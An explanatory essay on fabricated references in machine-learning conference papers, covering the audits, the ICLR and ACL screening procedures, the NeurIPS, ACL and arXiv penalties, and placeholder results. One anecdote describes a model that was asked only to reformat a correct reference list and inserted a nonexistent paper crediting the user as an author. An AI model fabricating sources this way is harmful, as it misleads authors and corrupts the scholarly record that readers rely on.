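Several audits have found false references in papers that had passed peer review. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 references that the company's software flagged and a person confirmed as false. Some are blatant, including two that give the authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and three with identifiers ending in "XXXX". Thirteen of the 100 come from one paper about uncertainty in language models.

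The usual figure for the number of affected papers is 53, which comes from the heading of GPTZero's list. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, and Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, both repeat it. The list now contains 51 papers, and GPTZero also gives that number in its opening paragraph, though the difference matters little.

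*HalluCitation Matters*, by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, covers all 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. The researchers found 20 papers from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%) with at least one false reference. These are minimum figures because the researchers mainly checked references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own conferences. Of the 275 papers from 2025, 154 were from EMNLP. The subject areas with higher rates at that conference included AI agents, model efficiency, and safety and alignment, all of which produce claims about language models.

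Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report a higher rate in *Phantom References*. They ran their tool RefChecker on accepted papers from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and the computer security conference USENIX Security. About one NeurIPS 2025 paper in twenty had at least two references that were probably false. Some award-winning papers also contained references that were probably false.

### Why the NeurIPS figures differ

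GPTZero's list covers about 1% of the papers it scanned, compared with the 5% that Russinovich and colleagues report. The gap would be even wider if both used a threshold of two false references, because only 29 of the 51 papers on GPTZero's list, or 0.6% of the papers scanned, have two or more.

The definitions don't explain the gap either. Russinovich and colleagues counted a reference only if the work does not exist or the author list is substantially wrong. GPTZero also counted smaller changes that it considers typical of language models, such as a reworded title, a guessed first name or a dropped co-author. With a broader definition and a lower threshold, GPTZero should have found more affected papers.

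The main reason is probably that GPTZero published only part of what it found. Shmatko and colleagues write that the scan found hundreds of false references, but they list exactly 100. The 51 papers are therefore a minimum count of the affected NeurIPS papers.

The 5% could also be too high. RefChecker looked up each reference in several databases and searched the web for those it couldn't resolve, and the published rate counts "likely" false references. Even a small error rate would matter. If each paper had 50 references, all of them real, and the software wrongly flagged 0.7% of them at random, about one paper in twenty would have at least two false alarms. But Russinovich and colleagues found that the rate rose at several conferences after the release of ChatGPT, which random mistakes by the software wouldn't explain. The share of NeurIPS 2025 papers with at least one false reference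 is almost certainly above 1%, but it is unclear how far above.

### ICLR's screening of submissions

NeurIPS told its reviewers in 2025 to flag false references, but this had not been enough. GPTZero also found 50 false references in papers under review for ICLR 2026, each missed by three to five reviewers. Some reviewers may have noticed a problem and let it pass. *GhostCite* reports a survey in which 44% of researchers chose to do nothing when they came across a suspicious reference.

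ICLR describes its own procedure in a retrospective on its 2026 review process:

1. Software extracted the references from each submission.
2. The software looked for them in several bibliographic databases and through a web search, and flagged those that seemed false.
3. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, examined the flagged references.
4. The program chairs, who run the whole selection, checked all the flagged references again by hand.
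5. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed false reference, which means that it rejected the paper without judging its merits.
6. Authors could appeal if they thought the chairs had made a mistake.

At least three people looked at each paper with a flagged reference. ICLR considered this necessary because the software had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references that gave the title of a foreign-language paper in English translation. The databases hold the original title, so a search for the translation finds nothing. A person can search for the cited authors or look through the journal issue.

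ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions and desk-rejected 779 (4%). That total includes rejections for other violations, and ICLR says only that the reference check partly explains why the total was higher than in past years. It has not published how many references the software flagged, how many the chairs confirmed, or how many appeals succeeded. Without these numbers, outsiders can't work out how precise the software was or how often three people still got it wrong.

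ICLR had wider rules about language models and required disclosure of their use. It also ran AI-text detectors on all submissions, but only passed the results to area chairs. False references were easier to act on than detector results because anyone can look up a reference, and there is no similar way to confirm that a detector is right.

### ACL's screening of accepted papers

ACL checked references at two stages. During peer review, reviewers spotted many nonexistent references, and ACL desk-rejected those submissions. The program chairs then ran an automated system on the final (camera-ready) versions of accepted papers, and they and the senior area chairs reviewed every citation it flagged. They confirmed that over 100 accepted papers cited works that do not exist, and ACL rejected all of those papers.

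In their statement, the chairs expressed regret and acknowledged that some authors might already have made travel plans. They defended the decision by arguing that a citation asserts a relationship between two works, so a false one damages the scholarly record, and other people may copy it. It made no difference to them whether a person or a model had made up the reference. ACL's executive later decided that the rejected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so their authors couldn't just delete the false reference and publish.

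| | ICLR 2026 | ACL 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the software scanned | Submissions | Final versions of accepted papers |
| Who confirmed the flags | Area chairs, then program chairs | Program chairs and senior area chairs |
| Papers rejected | Some of 779 desk rejections | Over 100 |
| What authors could do | Appeal | Resubmit as normal |

### Early and late screening

Screening only accepted papers is less work for the conference. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, so checking those would have covered about a quarter as many papers as checking all submissions. But late screening is harder on reviewers and authors. By the time ACL rejected about 100 papers, reviewers had already spent time on them and the authors had been told that their papers were accepted.

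ACL's chairs said they used an automated system at the final stage because the papers no longer had to be anonymous. ICLR scanned submissions during review, so anonymity doesn't seem to rule out an earlier check.

A late check does have the advantage of covering the version people will read. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, describes a friend who gave a model a complete and correct reference list just before a deadline and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a paper that does not exist and listed the friend as one of its authors, alongside some famous researchers. If this happened while an author was preparing the final version, a check of the original submission would miss it.

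It would be better to scan papers at both stages and to let authors run the same software before they submit, as *HalluCitation Matters* recommends. Authors can clear false alarms faster than anyone else, since they should already have the cited papers. They would also have no excuse if a false reference turned up later.

### The cost of human review

Scanning is cheap and fast. Russinovich and colleagues say that scanning a whole conference once costs about $0.04 per paper, so scanning all of ICLR's submissions would cost less than $800. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that CiteAudit, the checker built by Shi and colleagues, processes ten references in about two seconds.

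The main drawback of screening is the time it takes people, and neither conference has published how many hours its chairs spent. A rough calculation suggests the total could be large. The papers examined in *HalluCitation Matters* have about 42 references each, and at that rate ICLR's submissions would contain about 820,000. According to The Decoder, CiteAudit gets 97.2% of references right. If it did as well on ICLR's submissions, it would misjudge about 23,000 references, most of them genuine. At two minutes each, looking those up would take one person more than 750 hours, and ICLR had several people look at each flagged paper.

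*HalluCitation Matters* reports that the software flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked all the flagged papers by hand, stopping at the first false reference in each, and confirmed a false reference in 295 of them. The other 90% had no confirmed false reference. The share of papers with a confirmed false reference depended heavily on how many flags a paper had.

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers checked | Papers with a false reference | Share |
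|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |

Software errors tend to be scattered across papers, while false references often come in groups. A conference short of time could therefore check only papers with three or more flags. In this audit, that would have reduced the number of papers to check from 2,950 to 168. But it would have found only 96 of the 295 affected papers, because most of them had just one or two flags.

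Denny and colleagues' audit of computing education papers had an even lower yield. They searched by hand for 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 were false, with a second person checking those that the first couldn't find. They also examined 828 references whose authors didn't match the publisher's record. In 229 of these, the error was only in the publisher's extracted copy of the reference. A reviewer who compared two database records without opening the paper would have wrongly attributed these errors to its authors.

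### Whether a false reference invalidates a paper

NeurIPS has been more lenient than ICLR and ACL. After GPTZero published its list, the NeurIPS board told Fortune that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the content of those papers was "not necessarily invalidated". The board suggested that authors might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference.

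At least one entry on GPTZero's list fits that explanation. A paper on automated scientific discovery cited "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation", by Azabou and others. GPTZero could not find this work. The paper's authors later said that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference and that they had meant to cite "Mine your own view", a real paper with Azabou as first author. The explanation is less convincing for the paper with 13 false references, most of which resemble no particular work.

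The NeurIPS 2026 handbook states that hallucinated citations violate the conference's Code of Conduct and that authors must make sure all content is correct, including text, figures and references (NeurIPS, 2026).

Jessica argues that the board was still too lenient. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so a false reference is invented evidence, and a conference should treat it like an invented experimental result. On this view it doesn't matter how many references are false, whether it was an accident, or whether the main results are probably right. Machine learning researchers know that models make up references, so those who don't check theirs have decided that accuracy isn't a priority. Jessica cares less about whether NeurIPS lets the 2025 authors correct their papers than about the signal its decision sends to future authors.

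The board is right that a false reference doesn't make a proof wrong or change the result of an experiment. But it leaves the sentence that cites it unsupported, and how much this matters depends on the sentence. One reader of Jessica's post pointed out that many citations are a formality, such as a health paper citing a study to show that a disease is bad. A false reference there doesn't affect the findings, but if the reference supports the score that a new model supposedly beat, the paper's main claim may fail. Treating every false reference like an invented result ignores this difference, though a conference with thousands of papers may need a simple rule.

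*HalluCitation Matters* opposes penalties for a different reason. Someone who cites an invented paper may not have used a model at all. Google Scholar listed a nonexistent 2024 paper on getting around the safeguards of language models, and at least two real papers cited it. Authors who copied the entry were careless, but they may not have known they were citing something a model could have written. The three researchers recommend asking for corrections when a paper has only a few false references. *HalluCitation Matters* appeared in the proceedings of ACL 2026, which rejected over 100 papers for false references.

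However, there is a good argument for ACL's decision. Submissions had already been rejected for false references that reviewers happened to notice. If ACL had allowed corrections to accepted papers with the same fault, authors with less attentive reviewers would have been treated more leniently.

Penalties may also fall more heavily on small and early-career teams. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references were especially common in these teams' papers, and such teams may have fewer co-authors to catch a mistake and more to lose from a rejection. That is a reason to give authors a checker before they submit, but it doesn't justify leaving false references in the record.

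*A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* suggests that conferences stop expecting a detailed survey of earlier work in each paper. Authors would instead link to a recorded AI-assisted search, including its queries, the papers it retrieved and its analysis. This would remove many of the references that authors add only for show and let readers see where the remaining ones came from. It wouldn't help with references that support specific claims elsewhere in a paper.

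### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv announced the harshest penalty in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote on X that authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. After that year, arXiv will accept their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first. 404 Media quotes Dietterich's examples of such evidence, which include hallucinated references and leftover comments from the model, such as an offer to make further changes. The Next Web describes the ban as the first formal penalty of its kind by a major preprint platform.

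The announcement, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces, is based on a rule that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, however they were produced. Dietterich argues that if the authors clearly didn't check what the model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper", a view nearly opposite to the NeurIPS board's.

That goes too far as a general rule. One false citation in Olivia Chen's declaration, for example, didn't make the arithmetic wrong. But it makes more sense for the kind of evidence Dietterich describes. A reference by "Firstname Lastname" shows that nobody read the list, so it is reasonable to wonder what else nobody read. Listing one wrong co-author for a real paper is much weaker evidence. Because false references can also come from databases, arXiv will sometimes have trouble proving that a model was responsible.

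Enforcement is another problem. One reaction appeared in the Times Higher Education headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. arXiv's moderators stop only a fraction of invented references, so many offenders will go unnoticed unless arXiv starts to scan reference lists. Tay notes that the policy appeared on X and not on a formal page of arXiv's website, though Dietterich also explained it in an interview with *Nature*.

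### What the screening leaves unchecked

The procedures at ICLR and ACL cover only the third of the five steps in checking a claim, confirming that the source exists. They do not test whether the source is reliable or supports the sentence that cites it. A reader who finds a claim about a language model in a screened paper can be more confident that the paper's references exist, but still has to read them to see whether they support the claim.

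Some tools attempt the fourth step. Tay describes SemanticCite, which compares a claim with the full text of the cited paper and classifies the claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. No conference seems to have tested such a tool on its submissions. GPTZero checked whether the sources cited in KPMG's report existed and supported its claims, but an expert had to compare 33 sources with the claims. ICLR's submissions contain hundreds of thousands of references, so it would be more realistic to check support only for the few citations on which a paper's main claims depend.

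Reference checks also can't detect invented results. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, searched ICLR 2027 submissions and arXiv papers for signs of unfinished experiments and confirmed them by hand. Shah lists 20 submissions and ten arXiv papers. Some contain notes that the reported figures are placeholders, to be replaced with real measurements before submission. One submission has such a note in five of its tables. Others have blanks or "TBD" where results should be.

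Shah cautions that these notes don't establish whether the authors ran the experiments, used AI or meant to mislead anyone. An author might have added the real figures and forgotten to delete the note. But until the authors explain, nobody should cite those figures as evidence of what a model can do, even if every reference in the paper is real. Searching a paper for words such as "placeholder", "simulated" and "TBD" takes a few seconds and would catch papers whose authors left the note in.
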